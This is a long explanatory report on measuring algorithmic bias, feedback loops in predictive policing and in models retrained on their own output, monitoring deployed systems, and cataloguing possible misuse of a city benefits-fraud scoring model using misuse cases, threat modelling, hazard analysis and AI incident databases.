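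*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) also uses US labour data, and describes any under-representation of women as amplification. In its most extreme case, women are 82 percent of American social workers but only 22 percent of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1. The generator reversed the real pattern rather than exaggerating it, so "amplification" is the wrong word. The distortion is still serious, but a tester who called it amplification would look for the wrong cause.

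### When a model repeats an injustice exactly

The main objection to measuring amplification is that a model can score zero while preserving an unjust pattern. Suppose loan officers approved 60 percent of men but only 40 percent of women who were equally likely to repay. A model that approves the same shares would show no amplification but would leave the women no better off.

Wang and Russakovsky accept this objection. Their measure assumes that the training labels are correct, so they recommend it for tasks such as detecting automated social media accounts, where a true answer exists, and warn against using it alone to judge predictions of crime. They found that COMPAS's amplification was close to zero at almost every cutoff, although its false positive rates differed greatly by race. The measure's scale also makes amplification look small. At ProPublica's cutoff, the gap in flags was twice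 the gap in reoffending, but the Broward figures give an amplification of only 0.06.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, arguing that if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that matches arrest records is inaccurate about crime, and reducing its racial disparity may not make it any less accurate about crime. This is true if the records are biased enough. But they also note that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who is arrested, which makes it hard to tell how large a correction would be justified.

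A score of zero still helps a developer decide what to change. If a model amplifies a disparity, the developer can adjust the cutoff, collect more examples or change the sampling settings. If the model only reproduces a disparity, those changes will at best reproduce the injustice in the data, and the developer needs better labels or a different target, as with the American health-care model that predicted costs.

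### Whether language models exaggerate human biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five studies for their claim that language models amplify human biases, but the studies do not establish it as a general rule. One tested an image generator and, as Roos and colleagues point out, compared its pictures with real-world statistics rather than its training data. Two others concern habits of reasoning, such as cognitive dissonance, rather than the treatment of social groups.

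The study of dialect is more relevant because it found that the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than those people now express openly. But people may conceal prejudice when researchers ask about it, while the study tested the models for it indirectly. Part of the difference may therefore come from comparing unlike things, as with the captions and prompts.

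Researchers also define amplification in incompatible ways. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which tests a medical language model, counts a result as amplification when the model's difference between groups is in the opposite direction from the difference in the clinical notes. By that definition, a model that doubled an existing disparity would not count as amplifying it.

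A sounder test would trace where a model's disparity departs from the real one. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to racial differences in substance abuse and chronic disease, and to differences in income between men and women. The method separates the direct effect of group membership from effects that pass through other characteristics, such as education. This separation is useful because a language model describing an imaginary person can distort the person's education as well as their income, whereas an ordinary scoring model takes education from real records. The method can show how much each distortion changes the overall gap.

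The hiring tests by Gao and colleagues count against a general rule that models amplify bias. Only the oldest model shared human employers' preference for White-coded names, and its gap was about as large as theirs in percentage points.

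## Tracking bias that grows through repeated use

A system can pass a bias test at launch and still create disparities later, because its outputs can change the data it learns from and the judgment of the people who use it. The amplification measures described so far compare a model with a baseline only once, so they miss a gap that widens a little each time a developer retrains the model.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

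Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments send patrols there. Officers record the crimes they find, so a district with more patrols can produce more records even if it has no more crime than other districts.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime in two districts. Each day, a department with a single officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to that ball's district. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball for that district. Crimes in the other district go unrecorded.

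Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but past policing has left 6 records for A and 4 for B. One run might begin like this, leaving out days when the officer finds nothing.

| District where the officer finds a crime | A's records | B's records | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| A | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| A | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| B | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| A | 9 | 5 | 64% |

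New records never correct the starting imbalance. On average, the system reproduces the old bias, with A getting 60 percent of patrols across many runs, but a single run can end far from that average. A's long-run share follows a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. A ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols in about one run in six, and B ends up with more than half in about one in four.

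If crime rates differ even slightly, the model amplifies the difference. Ensign and colleagues showed that if officers find crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. This could take a very long time. If each district started with ten records and chance played no part, the department would have to record about 30,000 crimes before the second district's share reached two-thirds. A larger difference speeds this up, and so does discarding old records. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, where 1 percent of records expired each day, the busier of two districts was receiving nearly all the patrols within 1,000 days, although its fair share was 56.7 percent.

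Residents' crime reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If these reports and crimes discovered by police count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crime.

The researchers correct for this bias by discarding more records from places that police visit more often. If 90 percent of patrols go to district A and the rest go to district B, the department keeps one in ten of the crimes officers find in A and nine in ten of those they find in B. Districts with equal crime then add records at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. A department can filter its data this way without changing the software. When the researchers tried this in simulations of PredPol, a widely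 used American product, its forecasts fluctuated around the true crime rates.

The correction does not help if officers record more offences in one district than in another for the same behaviour. It also requires every place to have some chance of a patrol, because reweighting the records cannot reveal crimes in places where police never go. In the jurisdiction studied in *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021), PredPol picked the 24 highest-risk squares in each police district every shift.

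### Evidence from real patrols

The Markup (2021), a newsroom, analysed 5.9 million PredPol forecasts for 38 American jurisdictions. The software forecast crime most often in areas with larger Black, Latino and poor populations, in line with existing arrest patterns. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in those areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. A feedback loop would occur only if officers followed the forecasts and recorded more crime as a result, and almost no department released data showing whether its officers did.

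*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when officers received maps from an algorithm with days when they received maps from a human analyst. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled in the squares marked on the maps on algorithm days, but those squares also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

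The Markup points out that PredPol's founders did this research. The trial's design also could not reveal a feedback loop that builds slowly. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same districts, so any crimes that officers recorded because of the algorithm would have been in the data available for both kinds of map. The algorithm used reports of burglary and car crime, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do.

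Jabri found more reason for concern in an unnamed jurisdiction of over a million people. In November 2019, its police changed the list of crimes that PredPol used, but the software kept generating forecasts based on the old list in the background. Jabri could therefore compare places where PredPol had sent officers with similar places where it would have sent them under the old list. Patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 forecast squares. They also widened racial disparities in arrests, because arrests of White people for serious violence fell and arrests of Black people in traffic incidents appeared to rise.

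These results suggest that the type of crime determines whether the loop corrects or reinforces itself. Patrols that deter burglary reduce the burglary records that attracted them, so the loop partly corrects itself. Patrols that lead police to record more traffic offences would attract further patrols if the software used those records.

The group that receives the extra policing can also vary. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback loops in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, but patrols mostly became concentrated in White neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than simpler maps of crime hot spots, but its bias grew faster.

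### Models trained on model output

A model can also affect its successors through the text, labels and images it produces. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a developer who adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model in each round, then retrains on everything. If one round of training shifts the bias by at most δ from the level in the training data, the total shift never exceeds:

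(m + k) ÷ m × δ

If a developer adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels each round, the multiplier is 5. If the shift is at most 2 points per round, the total is then at most 10 points, however many rounds follow. With equal numbers of human and model labels, the limit is 4 points. The result assumes that people keep labelling in the same way and that δ does not grow as the data accumulate.

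The limit is useful only when δ is small. In one experiment, half the images showed dogs, and the share that models labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80 percent of new labels came from models. The increase was much larger for the collection of activity photographs that includes the cooking images. Among activities mostly done by women, women filled about 70 percent of the roles in the data, 90 percent in the first model's labels, and 97 percent after 16 rounds. Most of that increase came before any feedback, so an ordinary test of the first model would have caught it.

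Always picking the likeliest answer exaggerates a majority, so how a model chooses its outputs also matters. In a test of text generation, repeated quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per passage when the model searched for the likeliest text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it picked words at random, roughly in proportion to their probability.

#### Fairness collapse in a small language model

In August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias can grow when a language model learns from its own writing. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 jobs. They then had the model write new endings for the biographies and trained it on the results, repeating this process for five rounds.

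After each round, the researchers asked the model to choose between a person's real job and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each job, they measured how much the model's accuracy differed between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into one figure that weights large differences more heavily.

| Training after the first human-written round | Gap at the start | Largest later gap | Gap at the end |
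|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Model-written endings, continuing from the last model | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Model-written endings, restarting from an earlier model each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies by the model, continuing from the last model | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |

The model's score on a general-knowledge test also fell, from 42 to 32 percent, when it trained on its own endings. In the control group, which trained only on human text, the score fell almost as far, to 35 percent. Repeated training on biographies therefore explains most of the lost knowledge but not the growth in the gap. The model was already better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and that gap grew from 9 to 43 points.

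The gap in the last row may have narrowed because the model was performing worse for everyone. By the end, that model scored 25 percent on the general-knowledge test, about what guessing would produce, and was also worse at identifying jobs. The study covers one small model and one kind of text, so the size of the effect in leading models is unknown.

Generated data do not always increase bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20 and 100 percent of the training pictures with images from Stable Diffusion. Some measures of bias by gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone rose, while others fell. The researchers suggest that the original pictures already had similar biases, and that blurred faces in the generated ones gave models less to learn about people's appearance. They tested only one round of replacement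 and did not feed the new models' output into further rounds, so their results do not rule out bias that grows with repetition.

### When people absorb the bias

Using a biased model can make people more biased, even if the model itself doesn't change. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 people, published in 2024. In one, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. They chose "sad" 53 percent of the time, and an algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time. New participants who worked with the algorithm became more inclined to answer "sad", and the effect was stronger than when people worked with other people. In another experiment, participants became more likely to pick a White man as the financial manager after seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, which mostly showed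 White men.

Hiring advice can have a similar influence. In a 2025 experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose among job candidates. Without advice, or with neutral advice, they picked candidates of different races at about equal rates. When advice from a simulated AI system favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race in up to 90 percent of decisions. They resisted only blatant bias. The experiment shows that people follow biased advice while they have it, but not that they keep the preference afterwards.

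Human review worked better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates, and recruiters could use the list or search the CV database themselves instead. The table gives the impact ratios for women.

| Method | Women's rate divided by men's |
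|---|---|
| Recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| The software's top candidates, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Candidates whom recruiters contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Candidates whom recruiters found after checking the list | 0.876 |
| All candidates contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |

Recruiters clearly reduced the disparity in the software's recommendations. Kaya and Bogers also conclude that people and software together were fairer than people alone, but the evidence is weaker because recruiters chose when to use the list. The software's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, which implies about 0.68 in the others. That difference is proportionally almost as large as the one between 0.854 and 0.813, so the mix of vacancies could explain most of the apparent benefit.

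The two hiring studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender from recruiters, who could also look beyond the list. Participants in the Washington experiment could tell the candidates' race. Time may also matter, since women made up a larger share of the people Jobindex recruiters contacted than of those whose profiles they only viewed. But professional review is not enough by itself, since doctors barely corrected the racial disparity in the American health-care programme.

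### Monitoring a system in use

An organisation can detect feedback only if it records what the system recommended and what people then did. For each case it should save the inputs as they were at the time, the model version, the score, the cutoff, whether an employee saw the recommendation, and the final decision. It should also record how it learned the outcome, because a crime that a resident reported is different evidence from one that a patrol found, as is a fraud case found by a random check from one that the model flagged. Developers should label model-generated training data for the same reason.

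The most useful disparities to recompute are differences between groups in selection rates for each job or district, in error rates among randomly checked cases, and in how often staff overrule the system. The organisation should also track each group's share of new training records, because a feedback loop may appear there first.

An agency should repeat these checks whenever it retrains the model or changes a cutoff, and otherwise as often as the number of cases allows. Detecting a gap like the one in Amsterdam's pilot would take about 3,200 people per group, or eight months of data for an agency that handles 400 people from each group a month. Testing every month at the usual 5 percent level would also give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Each check should compare current figures with those at launch, because a gap that grows by half a point a month may never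 look alarming when compared with the previous month's.

#### Randomly chosen cases

Random checks reveal outcomes that an agency would otherwise miss. Suppose an agency investigates every flagged claim and a random 2 percent of the 10,000 it did not flag. If it finds fraud in 6 of those 200, each represents 50 claims, so it would estimate 300 missed cases. The true number could plausibly be from about 110 to 640, so the agency would need a larger sample, or several months of results, to compare groups. If it uses the sampled claims for training, it should also count each one as 50.

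Police can randomise patrols too. Kapustin describes a tool in Chicago that randomly chooses which high-crime areas to show officers. This helps measure the effect of patrols in those areas, but it doesn't measure crime in areas the tool never shows.

#### A loop or a change in the population

If the gap between two groups' flag rates grows, for example from 3 to 8 percentage points, the model may have changed or different people may now be applying. An organisation can tell these explanations apart by keeping the original model and a sample of the original cases.

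| | Cases from launch | Current cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3 points | 4 points |
| Current model | 7 points | 8 points |

Here the change in cases adds one point and the change in the model adds four. Jobindex provides a real example of the first comparison. Nobody retrained its model during the 27 months studied, but the ratio of women to men among its top recommendations slowly rose, so Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to changes in the CV database. Barcelona's agency had no such fixed point of comparison, which is one reason nobody could explain its shrinking gap.

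A model may change because of a feedback loop or because it has learned about a real change in behaviour. Random checks can help distinguish the two. If they show that fraud rates have stayed the same in both groups while flag rates have moved apart, feedback is a likely cause.

Even if the cases themselves have changed, a feedback loop may be the cause, since people who expect rejection may stop applying. To test for this, an organisation can introduce the system in some randomly chosen offices before others and compare who applies. It should keep the training data from the two groups of offices separate, or the system's influence will spread to the offices that are not yet using it.

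## Listing how a system could be misused

Bias tests and monitoring measure how a system treats people, but they do not reveal who might abuse it. To anticipate abuse, a team needs a list of possible misuses, preferably before launch, when a safeguard may cost no more than an extra clause in a contract. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. State what the system is for and where its use ends.
2. List what it offers anyone who has access to it.
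3. List the people and organisations that could get access.
4. Ask what each of them could want from it.
5. Write down each misuse, including the condition that makes it possible.

Suppose a city pays benefits to 20,000 households and buys a model that scores each claim for the risk of overpayment. Every three months, the city's fraud team checks the 500 highest-scoring claims.

### The purpose and its limits

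The city might state the purpose as "helping fraud investigators choose which current claims to check". It could then set four limits: only the fraud team sees the scores, nobody stops a payment because of a score alone, the fraud team sets the cutoff according to how often checks find an overpayment, and the city deletes scores after six months. Reversing each limit gives the first misuses to list, such as stopping a payment because of a score alone. If the city stated a vaguer purpose, such as "protecting public money", hardly any use would count as misuse.

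Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends a similar first step, borrowed from developers of self-driving cars, who specify the conditions in which a car should work. Khlaaf argues that without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks. A team that uses a chatbot for several jobs should therefore draw up a list for each.

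Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers must also start from the intended use. They document it along with reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the standard defines much as the EU's AI Act does. The definition covers honest mistakes and shortcuts as well as deliberate abuse, so it prompts a team to consider people whom methods that start by imagining an attacker tend to miss, such as an overworked investigator who cites the score in a report because there is no time to gather evidence.

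### Who could want what

The city's system has three features that could be misused: it ranks people, stores personal data and appears objective, since a number from a computer can seem harder to dispute than an official's hunch. Six kinds of actor might want to exploit these features: the city itself, other agencies, individual employees, the vendor, claimants and outsiders. Pairing each feature with each kind of actor gives 18 combinations to consider. The city and its employees need separate entries because their aims can differ. For example, the city may want to save money, while an employee may want to find an ex-partner's address.

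Developers working alone can easily overlook powerful actors. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) identified nine groups with a role in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, including complaints staff, privacy officers and the city's executive board. The alderman responsible for welfare coordinated with the department on how many people the model would nominate for re-examination, so a politician could influence how many people came under suspicion without changing the model itself.

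Actors can misuse a system without being malicious. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, found that Dutch benefit agencies face conflicting demands. They must both serve and police claimants, and treat people as individuals while standardising decisions to save money. A team can ask what each actor would do if one of these demands suddenly became more urgent.

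### Writing each misuse down

The entry format comes from software engineering, where developers describe what a system should do in "use cases", such as a customer ordering goods. Sindre and Opdahl (2000), in *Eliciting Security Requirements by Misuse Cases*, proposed adding misuse cases, which describe what a system should not allow. Their later paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, provides a template that includes the misuser, the preconditions, the worst outcome and the people harmed. A shorter version of the template is enough for a first list.

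| Actor | Action | Victims | Condition that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration service | Uses scores to choose which foreigners to investigate | Migrants who claim lawfully | The city can share scores without a new approval |
| City employee | Looks up an ex-partner or neighbour | The person looked up | Staff can open any file, and nobody reviews their searches |
| City finance office | Lowers the cutoff to meet a savings target | Honest claimants who would otherwise escape a check | The office that needs the savings controls the cutoff |
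| Payments office | Stops a payment because the score is high | Honest claimants with high scores | Staff can act on a score without other evidence |
| Dishonest claimants | Change what they report to lower their scores | Taxpayers, and honest claimants checked in their place | The model relies on information that nobody verifies |
| Vendor | Uses the data to build a product for landlords | All claimants | The contract does not forbid reuse |
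| Outside fraudster | Poses as an investigator and demands money from people with high scores | Claimants with high scores | Copies of the scores exist outside the city's secure system |

The last column is the most useful for prevention, because removing the condition it lists blocks the misuse. Sindre and Opdahl advise against designing the defence at this stage, since a team that starts debating passwords will stop looking for misuses. They also recommend naming actors precisely. "An employee in a custody dispute" suggests a motive and a victim, which "a malicious insider" does not.

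Arithmetic can show whom a misuse would harm. Suppose 150 of the 500 highest-scoring claims contain an overpayment, but only 50 of the next 500 do. If the finance office doubles its checks from 500 to 1,000, staff will find a third more overpayments, but needless checks will rise from 350 to 800.

Treating a score as proof has a close precedent in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe (2025), in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, describe a tick box in the tax authority's files that meant a person's case needed further assessment. Debt collectors had been misinformed and thought it marked proven fraud, so people lost their right to a personal payment plan. This happened because one office misunderstood another's warning, without anyone hacking the system or disobeying a rule. The city should therefore ask who else will see its scores and what they will take them to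 mean.

Gaming can also harm honest people. If the number of checks is fixed, every dishonest claimant who drops out of the top 500 moves someone else into it. In Rotterdam, the number of times someone had been in contact about income was among the model's five most important inputs, so an honest claimant who learned this might also stop asking the city for advice.

### How function creep happens

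Function creep usually begins with a request that seems reasonable. The city might first tell the immigration service about proven fraud, which can affect a residence permit. A year later the service might ask for suspected cases too, and then for a monthly file of every foreign claimant's score. Each request is a small step from the one before, but the last has little to do with the system's original purpose of choosing which claims to check.

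Several things make these steps easy. The data already exist, so a new use costs almost nothing. Officials compare each request with what they already share, rather than with the original purpose. The people affected usually don't know about the request and so cannot object. The score also still seems authoritative when it is used for a new purpose, although nobody has tested whether a high risk of overpayment is related to immigration offences.

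Shared infrastructure removes another obstacle to misuse. Segeren and colleagues describe SUWInet, a Dutch network through which benefit agencies exchange data automatically. They found that politicians encourage this kind of data sharing, and that agencies may define the same term differently, so a figure that is correct for one agency can be wrong when another uses it.

Even careful projects face pressure to expand into new uses. *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness* (Steen, Timan and van de Poel, 2021) examines a Dutch police algorithm that searched old incident reports to estimate how likely someone was to be violent. The police planned to use it first for research and briefings, but already envisaged using it while officers were on their way to an incident. That second use needs its own review, because an error that an analyst could correct before a briefing might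 lead an officer to arrive expecting violence.

The city can guard against function creep by checking every request against the original written purpose, setting an end date for each data-sharing agreement, and deleting scores on schedule. Deletion is the most reliable safeguard because later governments cannot repurpose deleted scores.

### What other methods add

#### Threat modelling

Software engineers use threat modelling to find how someone could attack a system. They diagram how data move through it and examine each point where data pass between parties with different levels of trust. The well-known STRIDE checklist, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, covers six threats: impersonating someone, tampering with data, denying having taken an action, leaking information, disrupting the service and gaining unauthorised powers. This technical detail can reveal routes of attack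 that a discussion of motives would miss, such as a forgotten test database full of real claims.

Threat modelling is weaker at identifying harm by authorised users. Khlaaf points out that security work protects a system from its surroundings, while safety work protects the surroundings from the system. A threat model might leave out an immigration officer who uses a valid login to cause harm.

#### Abuse by partners and relatives

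An abusive partner may know the victim's password, share their phone and be able to answer questions about their childhood, yet security tests often assume that the attacker is a stranger. In 2018 Diana Freed and colleagues described how such abusers mostly use a product's ordinary features, which takes no technical skill. To check for this, a tester plays the partner and, with the victim's phone and password, tries to find or change sensitive information.

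In the city's system, the tester might find a new address in a shared online account. The tester should also try making a false report. In the past, Rotterdam chose some people for re-examination because of tips from other residents. If a city fed such tips into its score, a vindictive ex-partner could use one to trigger an investigation.

#### Hazard analysis

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if someone failed to take it, took it when it was unsafe, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too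 late. Finally, they work out why each of these might occur.

If a claimant is cleared after a check but the clearance does not last, the model may pick the same person again three months later, because nothing in the file has changed. Buszydlik and colleagues identified this hazard in Rotterdam, where the city examined some people more than once while the model was in use. Threat modelling would probably miss it because no attacker is involved.

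#### Scenarios

Technology assessment grew out of efforts to advise governments on the wider effects of new technology, and the US Congress created an office for it in 1972. *Critical Foresight of Human-Computer Interaction* (Diefenbach, Stoll and Ullrich, 2025) reviews 40 methods for foreseeing the harms of new technology, from expert panels to stories about imagined futures. One of them, techno-ethical scenarios, explores how a technology and people's moral views might change each other.

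Scenarios are best for finding slow changes. After ten years of using the score, the city may have no investigators who can choose cases without it, and claimants may see constant scoring as normal. Steen and colleagues similarly ask whether police officers who always follow an algorithm's advice may become cogs in a machine. Such scenarios are speculative, and Diefenbach and colleagues rated only ten of the 40 methods as needing few resources.

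### Trials on machine learning

*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) gives the most detailed comparison of two safety methods on one machine-learning product. It applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to image generators. In FMEA, analysts go through a system's functions one by one and ask how each could fail. The researchers examined three stages: preparing the training data, building the model into a product, and a film-maker's use of that product. Each method produced 47 entries, and each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

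Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified problems between teams, such as safety staff sending their filtering requirements too late for engineers to use. Khlaaf considers FMEA unsuitable for AI because engineers designed it for hardware parts that fail at random, whereas software usually fails because of its design. The image-generator study suggests that FMEA can still prompt useful questions. But most entries in both analyses concern malfunctions and poor coordination, so a team that used only these methods could miss someone who abuses the system deliberately.

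In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), 30 people who assess the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies welcomed the structure that both methods would bring to their work. They doubted that the methods would suit models with no defined application, and one said it was hard to get anyone to write down a model of the entire system. These were first impressions, formed after an introduction of about five minutes to each method.

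In the Dutch studies, the narrower analysis produced more specific hazards. Buszydlik and colleagues examined a single model and found five specific hazards. Better explanations of the model's decisions could reasonably address only two of them. Segeren and colleagues analysed the national social security system and identified three broad hazards, such as "flawed information is used in algorithmic systems". They found it hard to derive specific safeguards at that scale. A city should therefore analyse one system and one use at a time.

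None of this research shows that the methods predict misuse better than an ordinary discussion among well-informed people. The image-generator study had no such comparison, and the analyses of Rotterdam and the childcare scandal came after the harms were known. Roel Dobbe co-wrote all three Dutch studies, so they are not independent endorsements of STPA.

### When to stop

In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond says that organisations use the fact that nobody can foresee everything as an excuse for not looking for possible harm at all. Hammond suggests studying similar products, asking people in the field for scenarios, and changing an assumption about the business to see what follows. For example, the city could ask what would happen if the vendor were paid for each overpayment found.

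A partial list can also help prevent misuses it leaves out, because one safeguard can block many of them. If the city reviews staff searches to protect employees' ex-partners, it will also deter employees from looking up celebrities or selling addresses, even if nobody thought to list those misuses.

A better version of the objection is that a long list can lead officials to think they have dealt with a system's dangers when they have only described them. A list of misuses also leaves out harm from the intended use, such as the stress of a needless check, and cannot settle whether the city should score its poorest residents at all.

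The city needs a stopping rule that does not depend on finding everything. Researchers who interview people often stop when they hear little that is new, as Delfos et al. (2024) did after speaking to 12 Dutch public-sector professionals about the risks of machine learning. The city could stop when it meets three conditions:

- Each of the 18 combinations has an entry or a written reason for having none.
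- The team has reversed every limit in the statement of purpose.
- Two sessions in a row, each with new participants, have produced no misuse that would need a new safeguard.

The new participants should differ from the original team, because people with the same job tend to miss the same risks. Delfos et al. interviewed data scientists, managers and supervisors, but no benefit claimants, who might have raised other risks. The city's sessions should include a claimant, a frontline investigator and someone who supports victims of domestic abuse. The list can also draw on past incidents and software aids.

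The city should reopen the list whenever it changes the purpose, the data, the cutoff or who has access. It shouldn't wait for evidence of harm, because a technology is easiest to change when it is new and little is known about its effects. By the time the harm is obvious, people have come to depend on the technology. Researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

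## Adding to the list from past incidents, affected people and language models

On its own, a design team can list only the misuses its members can imagine. It can find others by reading records of past incidents, asking the people a system affects and prompting language models. Researchers have mostly measured whether people consider these suggestions relevant or plausible, which is easier than finding out whether the harms later occur.

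### What incident databases contain

Three public databases supply most of the records. Editors choose and describe the cases in the AI Incident Database and in AIAAIC, a similar repository. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that groups related news reports.

*Whose Risks Count?* combined the three into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It counted each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any lawsuits that followed, as one incident. A language model read each record and the articles it cited, and labelled the type of risk, who suffered and which organisations had built or used the system. The model had to support every label with a quotation. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a person's.

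Incident databases depend on press coverage, so they over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world and miss cases that journalists never reported, however carefully the entries are coded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, and in 112 of them the reports had too little detail to classify the harm to individuals. According to MIT's *Incident overview*, the most common purpose of the systems involved in incidents is generating deepfake videos. Reporters can see these videos for themselves, but they are much less likely to hear about a city employee who looks up an ex-partner's address in a benefits file. A team can therefore use a database to learn that a misuse is possible, but not to estimate how common it is or to rule out misuses it doesn't list.

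#### Misuse and intended use

*Whose Risks Count?* also separates misuse from harm in intended use, which includes harm from a system's errors, bias or poor design. It does not give the share of incidents under each label. The closest figure is from a separate classification by type of risk, in which 43 percent of the 9,001 incidents fall under malicious actors and misuse. That category centres on deliberate harm, so it probably leaves out much careless misuse, such as an official treating a score as proof of fraud.

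#### What companies leave out

The researchers then checked whether companies had warned investors about the risks behind these incidents. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had made filings both before and after. For half of these incidents, no company disclosed that type of risk at either time.

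| Type of incident | Share never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, errors and attacks on the system | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, toxic content, employment and unsafe use | 55–64% |
| Disinformation and mass surveillance | 97% |
| Damage to the information ecosystem | 100% |

The share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation, remained almost entirely absent.

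A company that omits a harm from its filings may have foreseen it but judged it unimportant to investors. The pattern of omissions fits this explanation. When criminals run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, for example, the victims bear most of the losses. A team that copied its list from corporate filings would omit the same harms, and it would also see little misuse. Malicious use makes up only 8 percent of the 1,901 incidents, partly because many records of such cases name no company. The team should ask separately who could be harmed without being able to sue, complain or take their business elsewhere.

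### Finding the incidents that matter

Nobody designing a benefits model wants to read 9,001 cases. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a tool that ranks 2,034 AIAAIC incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes the product and every incident using the same eight features, such as the technology, field and type of user. The tool then calculates:

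relevance = σ(weights of the matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + constant)

The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The largest weights are for technology (1.178), field (1.058) and scale (0.940). An incident that matches a city's benefits model on all three gains 3.18 before conversion. One that matches only on type of output (0.762), users (0.650) and mode of interaction (0.489) gains 1.90, so it ranks lower if the texts are equally similar.

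Tang and colleagues compared the tool's top five incidents for 50 products with those from a simpler method that used text similarity alone. A judge preferred the tool's choice in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2 percent. For an email-marketing product, the tool found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

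However, the judge was GPT-4o, which had also produced the relevance ratings used to train the tool. The tool may therefore have learned to match GPT-4o's ratings more than a safety team's view of what is relevant. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs, with a colleague verifying the answers, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 percent. This agreement is reassuring, but the check was not independent because a member of the research team made the judgments.

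The tool also won 85.3 percent of comparisons for products launched in the 20 months after its training data ended. This shows that it can handle newer products, but not that the incidents it chose resembled what later went wrong with them. A revised version won 91.4 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable because the researchers had changed the judge's criteria as well as the tool.

In a separate study, 21 students and researchers drew up a risk assessment, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated the revised versions higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so the higher ratings could be due to the tool, the extra time spent on the task, or both.

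In one failure, the tool matched a business-intelligence product with a case about ChatGPT's use of personal data. The judge preferred the simpler method's choice, a case in which a company used AI to deny insurance cover for care. A city team should therefore also search by how the harm happened, for example "score used to refuse payment", whatever the technology or field.

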